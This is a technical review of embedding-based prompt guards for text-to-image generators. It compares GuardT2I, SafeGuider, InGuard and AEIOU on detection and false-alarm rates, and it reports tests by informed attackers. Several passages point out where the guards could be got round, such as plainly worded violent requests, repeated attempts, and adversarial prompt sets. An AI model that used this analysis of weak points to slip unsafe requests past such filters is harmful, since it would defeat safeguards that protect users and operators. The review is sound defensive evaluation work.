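For each prompt, GuardT2I does the following:

1. The language model writes the translation.
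2. The word check, which Yang and colleagues call the Verbalizer, searches the translation for entries on a word list. If it finds one, GuardT2I stops the generation of the image.
3. If it finds none, the sentence-similarity check compares the translation with the original prompt. It uses a public model that converts sentences to vectors and returns a score close to 1 when they have much the same meaning. GuardT2I stops the generation if the score is below a threshold.
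4. If the prompt passes both checks, the generation continues.

The word list used in the tests had 25 entries, which Yang and colleagues describe as mainly pornographic. Developers can change the list at any time without retraining. The check searches the translation for these words, so it catches a euphemism in the prompt if the language model translates it into a listed word.

The published list looks hastily made. One entry appears twice, and two are misspelt and so will not match a translation that spells the word correctly. Other entries, such as "breast", have innocent uses, so GuardT2I would probably block a prompt for a grilled chicken breast without reaching the similarity check.

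The paper gives five harmless prompts with their translations, and all five passed both checks.

| Harmless prompt | Similarity | How the translation differs |
|---|---|---|
| "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" | 1.00 | No difference |
| "Various types of bread and pastries on a plate" | 0.99 | Has an extra "on" at the end |
| "A rose pattern with many different flowers" | 0.98 | Adds "and roses" |
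| "an image of a birthday gift certificate" | 0.98 | Has "a gift certificate for a birthday" |
| "The view from a porch on a house with mountains in the background" | 0.90 | Repeats "of a house" and "with mountains", and omits the background |

Seven unsafe examples had similarities between 0.01 and 0.37, far below those of the harmless examples. Their translations all contained a listed word too, so either check would have caught them.

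### Results on six sets of unsafe prompts

Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I on six sets of unsafe prompts. I2P contains about 4,700 handwritten prompts from online communities. Its prompts avoid explicit words but lead to pictures of violence, self-harm, sex and other unsafe subjects. I2P-Sexual contains 200 of its sexual prompts. Computer programs generated the prompts in the other four sets, SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another embedding guard, describes the prompts in I2P and SneakyPrompt as natural-sounding. The prompts in MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D contain inserted symbols or odd tokens.

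The comparison covered five moderators that judge the text of the prompt: three commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and two open models, Detoxify and NSFW-text-classifier. The paper gives AUROC in percent, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. The false-positive rates below are measured at 95% detection.

| Moderator | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Mean false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
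|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I | 96.77% | 92.56% | 19.26% | 41.67% |
| OpenAI | 90.51% | 73.02% | 27.55% | 59.09% |
| Amazon | 87.48% | 69.67% | 49.59% | 95.56% |
| Microsoft | 77.19% | 54.25% | 62.67% | 98.32% |
| Detoxify | 73.22% | 51.83% | 54.41% | 90.83% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 73.04% | 57.97% | 79.33% | 94.45% |

Several averages in the paper are wrong. The text reports a mean AUROC of 98.36% for GuardT2I, but in the paper's table that is the result for P4D alone, and the mean is 96.77%. The paper also lists OpenAI's mean as 91.51%, but the six results average 90.51%. The text reports a false-positive rate of 18.39% for GuardT2I, 89.23% lower than the best competitor's, but in the table the rate is 19.26%, about 30% lower than OpenAI's. GuardT2I still has the best averages after these corrections, but by a smaller margin than the text reports.

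The results for each set show where the advantage lies.

| Test set | GuardT2I: AUROC | Best other AUROC | GuardT2I: false-positive rate | Lowest other false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.86% | 98.50% (OpenAI) | 6.50% | 4.40% (OpenAI) |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86% | 97.78% (NSFW-text-classifier) | 6.59% | 4.95% (Amazon) |
| I2P-Sexual | 93.05% | 91.93% (OpenAI) | 25.50% | 35.50% (OpenAI) |
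| I2P | 92.56% | 84.60% (OpenAI) | 34.96% | 59.09% (OpenAI) |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.91% | 99.42% (Microsoft) | 0.35% | 0.70% (OpenAI) |
| P4D | 98.36% | 95.68% (OpenAI) | 41.67% | 25.42% (OpenAI) |

On three of the six sets, another moderator blocked fewer harmless prompts than GuardT2I. But GuardT2I does fairly well on every set, whereas each of the others does badly on at least one. OpenAI's moderator, for example, has an AUROC of 98.50% on SneakyPrompt and 73.02% on MMA-Diffusion. GuardT2I's consistency is useful because an operator can't know which kind of unsafe prompt will arrive.

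The comparison is weak evidence about embedding guards as a group, because GuardT2I is the only one in it. Some of the moderators were also at a disadvantage on I2P, because it also covers self-harm and illegal activities. Microsoft's service focuses on sexual and offensive text, and Detoxify on pornography, threats, insults and hate.

On the P4D prompt set, GuardT2I has an AUROC of 98.36% but blocks 41.67% of harmless prompts when it catches 95% of the unsafe ones, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 5% of the unsafe prompts score below the threshold and 41.67% of the harmless prompts score above it, at least $0.05 \times 0.4167 = 2.1\%$ of all pairs of one unsafe and one harmless prompt are in the wrong order, and the AUROC can't exceed 97.9%. Both figures can be right only if the threshold caught at least 96% of the unsafe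 prompts, which could happen if several prompts had the same score. Otherwise, one of the figures is wrong.

Few operators would accept a false-positive rate of 19%, let alone 42%. Yang and colleagues also tested a threshold that blocks 5% of harmless prompts. At this setting, an average of 11.68% of unsafe prompts still succeeded across five of the sets. Two methods that steer or retrain the generator away from unsafe content did much worse, with average success rates between 62% and 72%. The comparison with these two methods covered only adult content because one of them removes only nudity.

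On P4D, 8.75% of the unsafe prompts succeeded at the 5% setting, so GuardT2I caught at most about 91%. Catching 95% of them makes the false-positive rate roughly eight times as high. A few unsafe prompts evidently match their translations as closely as many harmless prompts do.

### Most of the detection comes from the mismatch

Yang and colleagues tested each check on its own with four of the six sets. These are the AUROC results:

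| Check | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | I2P-Sexual | I2P | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word check alone | 53.30% | 80.20% | 53.25% | 51.85% | 59.65% |
| Similarity check alone | 97.39% | 97.17% | 91.42% | 92.41% | 94.60% |
| Both | 97.86% | 98.86% | 93.05% | 92.56% | 95.58% |

The similarity check does nearly all the work. Adding the word check raises the mean AUROC by only one percentage point.

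It is possible to estimate how often the word check found anything. If a check answers only yes or no, catches a share $D$ of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags a share $F$ of safe ones, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{D - F}{2}$$

An AUROC of 53.25% on I2P-Sexual means that $D$ was only 6.5 percentage points higher than $F$. If the check flagged no harmless prompts, it found a listed word in about one translation in fifteen. The figure is 3.7% for I2P as a whole and 60.4% for MMA-Diffusion. The paper's seven unsafe examples, which all failed the word check, are therefore not typical of most of the test sets.

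The short list has hardly any words for violence or self-harm, which is an obvious reason for the low score on I2P as a whole. That doesn't explain the score on I2P-Sexual, where the list fits the subject. There, the translations either described sexual content in words that were not on the list or did not reveal it. The AUROC doesn't show which, but an operator could find out by reading the translations.

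The experiment suggests that GuardT2I mainly detects prompts that its language model fails to reproduce. Yang and colleagues present it more ambitiously, as a way to uncover what the user really wants, but the model can fail to reproduce a prompt for reasons other than a hidden unsafe request. Detecting these failures would also explain why GuardT2I's AUROC exceeds 90% on all five I2P themes for which the paper reports results. The similarity check has no list of themes, so it can flag a prompt about self-harm as easily as one about sex.

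### Unsafe prompts in plain English

None of these tests measures how GuardT2I handles an openly worded unsafe request, so what follows is inference from the way the guard works.

If a user asks for a violent scene in one short, grammatical sentence, the language model should reproduce that prompt about as well as the one about the teddy bear with the birthday hat. The similarity score will then be high, and only the word check can block the prompt. Since almost all the words on its list are sexual, GuardT2I will probably let the prompt through. A word blacklist that included "murder" would do better in this case.

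The failures that Yang and colleagues report fit this prediction. GuardT2I passed a request for a fake news photo of Donald Trump in jail, with a similarity of 0.74, and a prompt about Thanos, a comic-book villain, with a similarity of 0.92. Both prompts came from I2P, and neither translation contained a listed word. The harmless view from the porch has a similarity of only 0.90, so no similarity threshold can block the Thanos prompt without also blocking the porch prompt.

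Yang and colleagues suggest adding names such as "Donald Trump" to the word list. That would catch the fake news photo, but it would also block every harmless picture of Trump that the language model translates correctly, because the word check ignores the rest of the sentence. They also suggest continuing to train the guard on feedback about its mistakes.

I2P seems to contradict the prediction. Its prompts are handwritten and sound natural, yet the similarity check alone reaches an AUROC of 92.41% on them. One explanation, which the designers had in mind, is that the embedding contains unsafe associations that the prompt's wording avoids. The translation would then state them openly and so differ from the prompt.

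Another possibility is that the language model, having learned from captions, has trouble with lists of style terms, whether the picture is safe or unsafe. Two of the seven unsafe examples are in ordinary English, with a string of terms for lighting, camera angle or artistic style. Their similarities are 0.10 and 0.37. Both translations mention nudity, as the first explanation predicts, but they are also confused and repetitive, and they lose much of the rest of the prompt.

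The difference matters because many people write harmless prompts in this style. If the second explanation is largely right, GuardT2I will block many of those prompts, and a test that uses only short captions as harmless prompts will not reveal the problem. All five harmless examples in the paper are short captions. A direct test would compare safe and unsafe prompts of the same length and style.

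### Misspelt harmless prompts

A typo can affect GuardT2I in two places. It changes the embedding, which may change the translation, and it stays in the original prompt, which the similarity check compares with the translation. In Latent Guard, a typo affects only the embedding, because the method doesn't use the text after encoding it.

The result for a misspelled prompt depends on whether the language model recovers the intended word. If it translates the embedding of "a phto of a dog" as "a photo of a dog", the similarity check compares two sentences that differ by one letter. The score should stay high, provided that the check's model tolerates the misspelling. If the misspelling has moved the embedding further and the translation is about something else, the score falls and GuardT2I blocks a harmless prompt.

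The paper did not specifically test typos, but two of its failure cases contain them. The prompt about Trump has "phto" for "photo", which the translation corrects. The other prompt, for the cover of a book on "crimiological theory", became a muddled sentence about theory and criminal consequences. The similarity was 0.63, and GuardT2I blocked the prompt. Two examples can't show whether the translation usually corrects typos. It is plausible that typos in common words such as "photo" do little harm, because the rest of the sentence helps the model restore them, while typos in rare words do more.

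Rare words can cause false alarms even when the user spells them correctly. GuardT2I also blocked a prompt for an image containing the words "malayalam", a language of southern India, and "kavithakali". The translation had "kavali and kavali" instead, and the similarity was 0.69. Yang and colleagues consider such false alarms less harmful because the image generator has difficulty depicting rare terms anyway. That is a reasonable point, but users who get a poor picture can still see that the generator doesn't know the term, while those who get a refusal may think their request was improper. These refusals would also mostly affect people who write about subjects, places and languages that are uncommon in the training captions.

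The Thanos prompt shows the opposite risk. The language model changed the prompt's phrase "grand theft thanos" to "grand theft auto", the name of a video game. The model evidently uses which words usually follow, as well as the embedding. This is useful when a prompt contains a typo, but it makes the translation weak evidence of what a particular user wanted. Yang and colleagues nevertheless offer the translation to operators as the reason for a refusal.

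The four failure cases also show that the threshold leaves little margin for ordinary prompts. GuardT2I passed a prompt with a similarity of 0.74 and blocked one at 0.69, so if the same threshold applied to both, it lay between those values. The porch prompt is ordinary and correctly spelt, but its similarity of 0.90 is already about a third of the way from 1.00 to the threshold. A typo that lowered its score by another 0.21 would get it blocked.

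### An attacker who knows the guard

Yang and colleagues also tested attackers with complete knowledge of both the generator and GuardT2I, starting from 100 unsafe prompts. At most 16% of the attempts passed the guard and produced an unsafe picture. When the attackers used twice as much computation, the highest success rate was 24%. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier success rate of more than 85% against the image checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

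The low rates come from a trade-off between passing GuardT2I and producing unsafe pictures. When 33% of the prompts passed, 36% of those produced unsafe pictures, but when 71% passed, 12.67% did. To pass the similarity check, a prompt has to resemble its translation. If the embedding still describes something unsafe, the translation is likely to be openly unsafe too, so a prompt that resembles it can't look innocent. The unsafe pictures that resulted also tended to be of lower quality.

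This is good evidence that hiding an unsafe request from GuardT2I is difficult, but weaker evidence that the guard is safe to rely on. The success rate is for a single prompt, and users can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 83%, so the operator would also have to limit repeated attempts after a refusal. The test counted a picture as unsafe only if Stable Diffusion's own image checker flagged it, and that checker may have missed some. The test also covered only disguised requests, and a user may not need a disguise if their plainly worded request contains no listed word.

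Yang and colleagues suggest that operators who hesitate to replace their current moderator run it in parallel with GuardT2I. That seems sensible for all operators, because a text classifier can catch openly worded requests that GuardT2I is likely to miss. But the two systems' false alarms would add up, except where both block the same prompt.

### Cost and effect on ordinary use

GuardT2I takes 0.059 seconds per prompt on an Nvidia A800 data-centre card, 0.033 for the language model and 0.026 for the similarity check. Together, the two components have 538 million parameters, about half as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and roughly 400 times as many as Latent Guard's trained layer. Their memory use may therefore matter more to an operator than the time they take.

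Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about 0.36 seconds per step on the same card. GuardT2I runs alongside it and finishes checking the prompt before the first step is complete, so users wait no longer. Yang and colleagues report that it responds about 300 times faster than an image checker. Most of that difference comes from the time Stable Diffusion takes to generate the image, so the advantage would be smaller with a generator that needs fewer steps.

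GuardT2I leaves the generator unchanged, so prompts that pass produce the same pictures as they would without it. The paper contrasts this with methods that alter the generator, but its measurements show little difference in quality between GuardT2I and ESD, which removes nudity by retraining. On FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones (lower is better), GuardT2I scored 52.10 and ESD scored 49.24. On a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, GuardT2I scored 0.1502 and ESD scored 0.1501. Neither measure counts the harmless prompts that GuardT2I refuses, which are its main drawback for ordinary users.

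## Guards that classify the embedding directly

Latent Guard depends on a concept list and GuardT2I on a language model, but an embedding guard can work without either. Its developers collect prompts labelled safe or unsafe, run them through the text encoder, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the embedding.

Liu and colleagues found this approach about five percentage points less accurate than Latent Guard on prompts from outside their dataset. Later teams report much better results. Qi and colleagues built SafeGuider around such a classifier, which they call a recogniser, and it missed at most 5.48% of the unsafe prompts in each of their test sets.

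### Why SafeGuider uses the EOS embedding

The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts, so it outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each for every prompt. SafeGuider's recogniser uses only one of these vectors, the EOS embedding.

The end marker's vector can summarise the prompt because the marker comes after every word, and CLIP's tokens can draw only on earlier ones. CLIP's training also compares this vector with the picture, which pushes the encoder to collect the caption's meaning there.

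Qi and colleagues looked for this effect in the encoder's attention weights. In every prompt of two test sets, the end marker drew on the other tokens more than any other token did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no earlier token can draw on the whole prompt. They also report that the end marker concentrates on meaningful words in the deeper layers, but for ordinary captions the share of attention going to those words rises only from 81.3% to 82.1%. The recogniser's results are better evidence that the EOS embedding contains enough information.

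Using one vector has a cost, because the recogniser judges only part of what the generator draws from.

### How far apart safe and unsafe prompts lie

Before training the recogniser, Qi and colleagues compared the EOS embeddings of three groups of prompts: safe captions from the web, unsafe prompts in natural language, and encoder-targeted prompts. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The discrepancy was 0.496 between the safe captions and the unsafe prompts in natural language, 0.993 between the safe captions and the encoder-targeted prompts, and 1.000 between the two unsafe groups.

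The last figure is surprising because an encoder-targeted prompt is supposed to have nearly the same embedding as an openly unsafe one, yet as a group these prompts lie as far from the other unsafe prompts as from the safe captions. Subject matter may explain part of this, since the encoder-targeted prompts are sexual and the other unsafe group covers seven kinds of harm. The encoder-targeted prompts may also match their targets only partially, in which case a classifier could recognise them by their oddness.

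The measured gap between safe captions and unsafe prompts in natural language is similarly ambiguous, because some of it could come from style. The safe group consists of plain captions, while one of the unsafe examples in the paper ends with lighting terms, an illustrator's name and an art website. GuardT2I's results on I2P raised the same doubt.

### Training the recogniser

The dataset contains 19,860 EOS embeddings, about 80% of them for training and the rest for testing:

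| Group | Source | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Conceptual Captions | 9,275 |
| Unsafe, natural language | META | 8,585 |
| Unsafe, encoder-targeted | MMA-Diffusion | 2,000 |

The safe captions include some with suspicious words, such as one about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones" and one about medical training for gunshot wounds. These make the recogniser less likely to rely on single words.

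The recogniser is a network with three layers that turns the 768 numbers into a safety score $p$ between 0 and 1. A prompt passes if its score is above 0.5. Training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \log p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{unsafe}}}\sum_{\text{unsafe}} \log(1-p_i)$$

Suppose there is one safe prompt, scored 0.9, and one unsafe prompt, scored 0.6, which the recogniser would wrongly pass. The loss is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.4 = 1.02$. If training lowers the unsafe prompt's score to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.21. Because the formula averages each group separately, the larger group doesn't dominate. This is ordinary cross-entropy with balanced groups, and nothing in it rewards diverse scores, although Qi and colleagues write that it encourages them.

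### Detection and false alarms

Qi and colleagues tested the recogniser on the reserved embeddings and on collections it had not been trained on. These are the shares of unsafe prompts it missed:

| Test set | In training data? | Sexual content | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| META | Yes | 2.05% | 1.34% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Yes | 1.12% | – |
| I2P | No | 5.48% | 1.40% |
| SneakyPrompt | No | 2.78% | – |
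| Ring-A-Bell | No | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| P4D | No | 0.46% | – |

The low rates on the four new collections suggest that the recogniser learned more than the quirks of its training prompts. They are more convincing than Latent Guard's results on outside data because the threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout. Liu and colleagues trained their weaker direct classifier only on captions written by a language model, so the choice of training prompts may matter more than whether a guard uses a classifier or a concept list.

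The false-alarm rates are also very low, at 0.70% on Conceptual Captions and 0.15% on COCO, a collection of photo captions. The first figure is less reliable because the test probably included captions from training. The paper's table lists about 9,000 captions for that set, but a held-out fifth of the 9,275 would be only 1,855. The second figure amounts to three refusals in 2,000 captions that the recogniser had not seen. Photo captions are easy cases, so neither figure shows how often the recogniser would block harmless prompts that are gloomier or more elaborate.

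### Changing a flagged prompt instead of refusing it

When SafeGuider's recogniser flags a prompt, a second step searches for words to leave out until the new embedding has a safety score of at least 0.8 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. It then generates a picture from that embedding. False alarms are less annoying as a result, because the user gets a slightly different picture instead of a refusal. In tests on sexual prompts, SafeGuider removed between 82% and 93% of the nudity that a detector found in the unguarded pictures, so refusing is still safer. The full system took 76.85 seconds per prompt, compared with 64.98 for the generator alone.

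### An attacker who knows about SafeGuider

Qi and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of the generator and the guard. At most 1.84% of the attempts passed the recogniser and produced a sexual picture, compared with 87.22% without SafeGuider. When the attackers focused only on passing the recogniser, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced an unsafe picture. Tests of GuardT2I showed the same trade-off between passing the guard and producing an unsafe picture.

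This result is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves, using one collection of sexual prompts and an automatic nudity detector to score the results. The percentages are consistent with a collection of 218 prompts, in which 1.84% would be four successful attacks. A better attack could succeed more often.

### InGuard: the same idea with larger encoders

SafeGuider's main tests used CLIP. *InGuard* applies direct classification to five newer generators, whose encoders are language models or vision-language models. Its classifier averages the vectors of all tokens:

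$$\bar{e} = \frac{\sum_i m_i e_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. The average makes sense for these encoders, because their training did not make an end marker the summary of a caption as CLIP's did. It has a drawback in long prompts, where one forbidden detail contributes only a small part of the result.

The classifier has three outputs. The first rates sexual content from 0 to 5, the second rates violence and gore on the same scale, and the third identifies copyrighted characters. The test policy forbids five of these characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. It allows lookalikes and other characters from the same films or series.

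To test the classifier, the InGuard team made 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese, mostly by having a vision-language model describe real pictures. Some of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to a forbidden category. The team compared the classifier with two ordinary text classifiers built on the compact multilingual encoders mE5 and mBERT. In the table, accuracy is the share of prompts for which a classifier chose the exact level or character, and the last column gives the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

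| Classifier | Added parameters | Sexual content | Gore | Characters | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | 282.0 million | 90.67% | 93.65% | 97.19% | 8.01% |
| mBERT | 181.8 million | 89.15% | 92.63% | 96.12% | 13.08% |
| InGuard on Z-Image-Turbo | 5.8 million | 93.01% | 95.20% | 98.15% | 6.56% |
| InGuard on Qwen-Image-2512 | 6.8 million | 93.19% | 95.51% | 98.23% | 4.97% |
| InGuard on HunyuanImage-2.1 | 6.8 million | 93.61% | 95.58% | 98.38% | 4.94% |
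| InGuard on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 15.8 million | 93.76% | 95.83% | 98.76% | 4.94% |
| InGuard on InternVL-U | 7.4 million | 93.21% | 95.52% | 98.23% | 3.80% |

InGuard is more accurate than mE5 in every category and on every generator, with fewer false alarms. The advantage is two to three percentage points for sexual content, about two for gore, and one to one and a half for characters.

The comparison gives little evidence about whether a generator's own embedding is special. The mE5 classifier is also a small network (about 4 million parameters) on top of a frozen encoder (278 million), so the main difference is that InGuard's encoders are much larger. A separate copy of Qwen3-8B might do just as well, but the operator would have to pay to run it. Avoiding that cost is a good reason to use an embedding guard even if it is no more accurate.

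The labels also call for some caution. Qwen3.7-Plus, an Alibaba model, labelled both the training and the test prompts, and most of the encoders belong to the same Qwen family, so they may share some of its mistakes. The InGuard team checked about 1,000 of its picture labels by hand and found over 98% correct, but that check did not cover the prompt labels.

A second test measured the share of prompts leading to unsafe pictures that the classifier flagged. Overall, the classifier caught 95.1 to 98.8% of them, depending on the generator, compared with 93.4 to 97.6% for mE5. Gore was the weakest category, with only 89.1% caught on HunyuanImage-2.1.

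Probably no prompt guard could have caught most of those misses. HunyuanImage-2.1 produced gore for 3.0% of the 7,896 prompts labelled free of it (about 237 pictures) and for 91% of the 2,104 gory prompts (about 1,914 pictures). Prompts labelled free of gore therefore produced 11% of the gory pictures, almost exactly the share that the classifier missed. This is one reason InGuard also checks the picture during generation.

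The opposite mismatch is more common. The classifier flagged between 35% and 47% of the prompts that led to safe pictures, and mE5 flagged about the same share. Many of these prompts asked for something forbidden, but the generator didn't draw it. FLUX.2-klein, for example, produced sexual pictures for only 30.5% of the sexual prompts. An operator would count flags on such prompts as false alarms only if they cared about the pictures and not the requests.

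### AEIOU: looking inside the encoder

SafeGuider and InGuard both classify the encoder's final output. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too late. CLIP's encoder has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head extracts different information from the prompt. The encoder then mixes the heads' outputs, so a sign of harm that was clear in a few heads can be hard to find in the final output.

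AEIOU therefore measures each head's contribution to the end marker's vector before the mixing. For each head, it compares the average contribution for safe prompts, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$, with the average for unsafe ones, $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$, and computes the direction that best separates them:

$$u = S^{-1}(\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})$$

where $S$ measures how much prompts within each group vary. A new prompt's score is its length along this direction, averaged over all heads. Suppose a head produces two numbers, which average (1, 2) for safe prompts and (4, 2) for unsafe ones, and the groups are equally spread in all directions. The separating direction then runs along the first number. A prompt at (3, 5) scores 3 on this head, and the second number makes no difference.

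After training on 2,000 prompts, AEIOU used the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to classify 98.95% of the remaining prompts correctly, and blocked 0.85% of the safe ones. A version trained without encoder-targeted prompts reached 98.73% accuracy. Encoder-targeted prompts must therefore share some internal features with openly unsafe ones, even though SafeGuider measured a large distance between the two groups.

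It is less clear whether AEIOU needs the separate heads. Wang, Chen and colleagues plot CLIP's final embeddings in two dimensions and show considerable overlap between safe and unsafe prompts, whereas Qi and colleagues show well-separated groups. The two studies used different prompts, and points that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in 768, as SafeGuider's low error rates suggest. AEIOU did better with CLIP's middle layers than with its last ones, which supports the case for using earlier layers. A direct test would compare AEIOU with a simple classifier trained on the final embeddings of the same prompts, but AEIOU was compared only with Latent Guard, GuardT2I and text moderators.

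The safe prompts also made the task easier. They were COCO captions, and Wang, Chen and colleagues removed every caption that contained a sensitive word, which took out the harmless prompts that a guard is most likely to block. AEIOU reached an accuracy of 95.83% with only ten training prompts, five safe and five unsafe. Harm may be that easy to detect inside CLIP, but the difference between photo captions and other kinds of prompt may also have helped.

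Informed attackers succeeded more often against AEIOU than against SafeGuider. Human judges counted about 28% of attempts as successful and an automatic judge counted 31%, compared with 75% and 79% when the generator had only a filter for sensitive words. Adding 25 of the successful prompts to the training data, with extra weight, reduced the rates to 6% and 7%. SafeGuider's rate was 1.84%, but this doesn't establish that it is the stronger guard, because the two tests used different prompts and judged success differently.

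### What direct classification gains and loses

Direct classifiers are fast. AEIOU takes 0.64 milliseconds per prompt with CLIP, and SafeGuider's recogniser raised the average generation time only from 64.98 to 65.02 seconds. Unlike Latent Guard, a direct classifier doesn't slow down as the list of forbidden subjects grows, though Latent Guard is fast enough that users would not notice the difference. A direct classifier also doesn't need memory for a language model, as GuardT2I does.

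A trained classifier needs labelled examples of everything it should block, whereas GuardT2I learned from unlabelled captions. The labels also define "unsafe", so an operator who adopts a trained classifier adopts someone else's policy. For example, InGuard's labelling rules give prompts with "dark atmosphere" a gore level above the threshold at which its text baselines block a prompt.

Adding a forbidden concept also takes more work. With Latent Guard, an operator who wants to ban a sixth cartoon character adds the name to the list. InGuard's classifier has no output for that character, so the operator has to collect prompts about it, label them and retrain the classifier. Training takes little compute because the classifier is small, but it takes time to choose good examples, including ones of similar characters that should remain allowed. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a design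 between these two, which keeps a memory of labelled prompts and classifies a new prompt by its distance from the nearest malicious and the nearest benign ones. Operators might be able to cover a new subject by adding examples to the memory, though the trained parts may still need updating.

A single safety score doesn't tell the user why a prompt was refused, whereas Latent Guard can name the concept it matched and GuardT2I can show its translation. InGuard's separate outputs at least identify the category. AEIOU can trace the score to particular words, and there is good evidence that they are the right ones. Of 100 prompts, 87 produced unsafe pictures, but only 5 did after the team deleted the words AEIOU had marked. SafeGuider's second step also ranks words by how much removing them raises the safety score, so an operator could show users that ranking.

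### Why a new encoder needs a new guard

All of these guards depend on the encoder they were trained with. A guard trained on CLIP's 768-number vectors cannot accept the 4,096-number vectors that the T5 encoder in FLUX.1 produces. Even if two encoders produce vectors of the same length, a guard trained on one usually won't work with the other, because training determines how similar the vectors for different prompts are, but not what each number represents.

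Suppose one encoder gives an unsafe prompt the vector (3, 1) and a safe prompt the vector (1, 3). A guard could block every prompt whose first number is above 2. If a second encoder produces the same vectors with the two numbers swapped, the cosine similarity between the prompts is still 0.6, and an image network trained with the second encoder would work just as well. But the guard would block the safe prompt and pass the unsafe one.

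A guard trained for one text encoder does not transfer to another, but the method used to build it can. *Keep It CALM* (2026) first measured unsafe and harmless prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder, then repeated the measurements with T5 and a larger CLIP model. The values changed, but the overall pattern stayed the same. AEIOU, trained separately for each encoder, was almost as accurate with the larger CLIP (98.75%) and T5 (98.53%) as with the original CLIP.

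A component trained for one generator can be reused unchanged in another that has the same encoder. *PromptGuard* (2025) adds trained vectors to a prompt to steer the picture away from unsafe content, and the vectors trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked in version 1.5, which has the same encoder. Qi and colleagues reused SafeGuider's recogniser for FLUX.1's CLIP encoder but had to train a new one for its T5 encoder. The success rate of sexual prompts then fell from 96.43% to 0.41% for those from Ring-A-Bell and from 64.55% to 6.44% for those from I2P.

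Qi and colleagues suggest avoiding retraining by running a separate CLIP encoder alongside any generator and using the existing recogniser to classify that encoder's output. This would work even if the generator's own encoder were secret. But the guard would no longer check the embedding that the image network receives, which was the main reason for using an embedding guard. A typo that changes the generator's embedding might leave CLIP's almost unchanged, or the reverse.

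## How far small changes of wording move an embedding

How far a typo or a stray comma moves an embedding depends on the encoder and the edit. Most of the evidence comes from image search, where a program encodes a query with CLIP's text encoder and ranks pictures by how similar their vectors are to the query's. If a typo changes the ranking, it has moved the query's embedding. Other researchers generated pictures from altered prompts and checked how well the pictures still matched the text. All of these studies measured the quality of search results or pictures. None tested a guard, which could be more or less sensitive than either.

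### Altered search queries

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran the most detailed of the search experiments. They searched about a million keyframes, stills that each represent one shot of a video, using 190 queries from TRECVID, an evaluation series for video search. Then they altered the queries and searched again. The alterations fall into three classes, shown here with invented examples for the query "a brown dog runs along the beach".

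| Class | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Typos, punctuation, upper or lower case | "a brwon dog runs along the beach" |
| Syntactic | Keeping only the keywords or nouns, with or without shuffling them | "dog beach" |
| Semantic | Synonyms and paraphrases | "a brown dog is running by the sea" |

The syntactic changes alter the meaning as well as the wording. "Dog beach" no longer mentions running, so it is reasonable for a search program to return different pictures. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, though they change the meaning less.

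The study compared seven encoders. Four are ordinary CLIP models of different sizes, trained on public image-text pairs published by LAION. LAION5B is a multilingual version. FARE2-H14 is a robust text encoder, fine-tuned to give an altered sentence nearly the same embedding as the original. EVA02-L14 uses Meta's language model Llama 3 as its text encoder. Most embedding guards were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses an OpenAI model that the study did not include, but the four ordinary models have the same basic design and training method.

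### Distance, instability and brittleness

Tran and Rossetto first measured how far each edit moved the query, using the cosine distance between the old embedding and the new one. They then measured how much the search results changed, which they call instability. Let $A_k$ be the first $k$ pictures for the original query and $B_k$ the first $k$ for the altered one. Then

$$\text{instability} = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{k} p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}, \qquad p = 0.99$$

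The fraction is 1 if both lists contain the same $k$ pictures and 0 if they have none in common. The factor $p^{\,k-1}$ shrinks as $k$ grows, so the top results count most. If an edit only swaps the first two pictures, the lists disagree at $k = 1$ and agree from $k = 2$ onwards, and the instability is 0.01. If the two searches have no pictures in common, it is 1. (The formula in the paper also divides each term by $k$. That is probably a misprint, because two identical rankings would then have an instability of about 0.95.)

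An edit that moves the embedding a long way will naturally change the results more than one that barely moves it. To find edits with a disproportionate effect, Tran and Rossetto compared instability with the distance moved. They call the result brittleness:

$$\text{brittleness} = \log\left(\frac{\text{instability} \times \text{inter-query distance}}{\text{intra-query distance}}\right)$$

The intra-query distance is how far the edit moved the embedding. The inter-query distance is the average distance between two different queries, and it corrects for encoders that place all their embeddings close together.

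Suppose the inter-query distance is 0.6. A full stop at the end of a query moves the embedding by only 0.01 but causes an instability of 0.3. With natural logarithms, its brittleness is

$$\ln\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.01} = \ln 18 \approx 2.9$$

A paraphrase moves the embedding by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.7, so its brittleness is

$$\ln\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.2} = \ln 2.1 \approx 0.7$$

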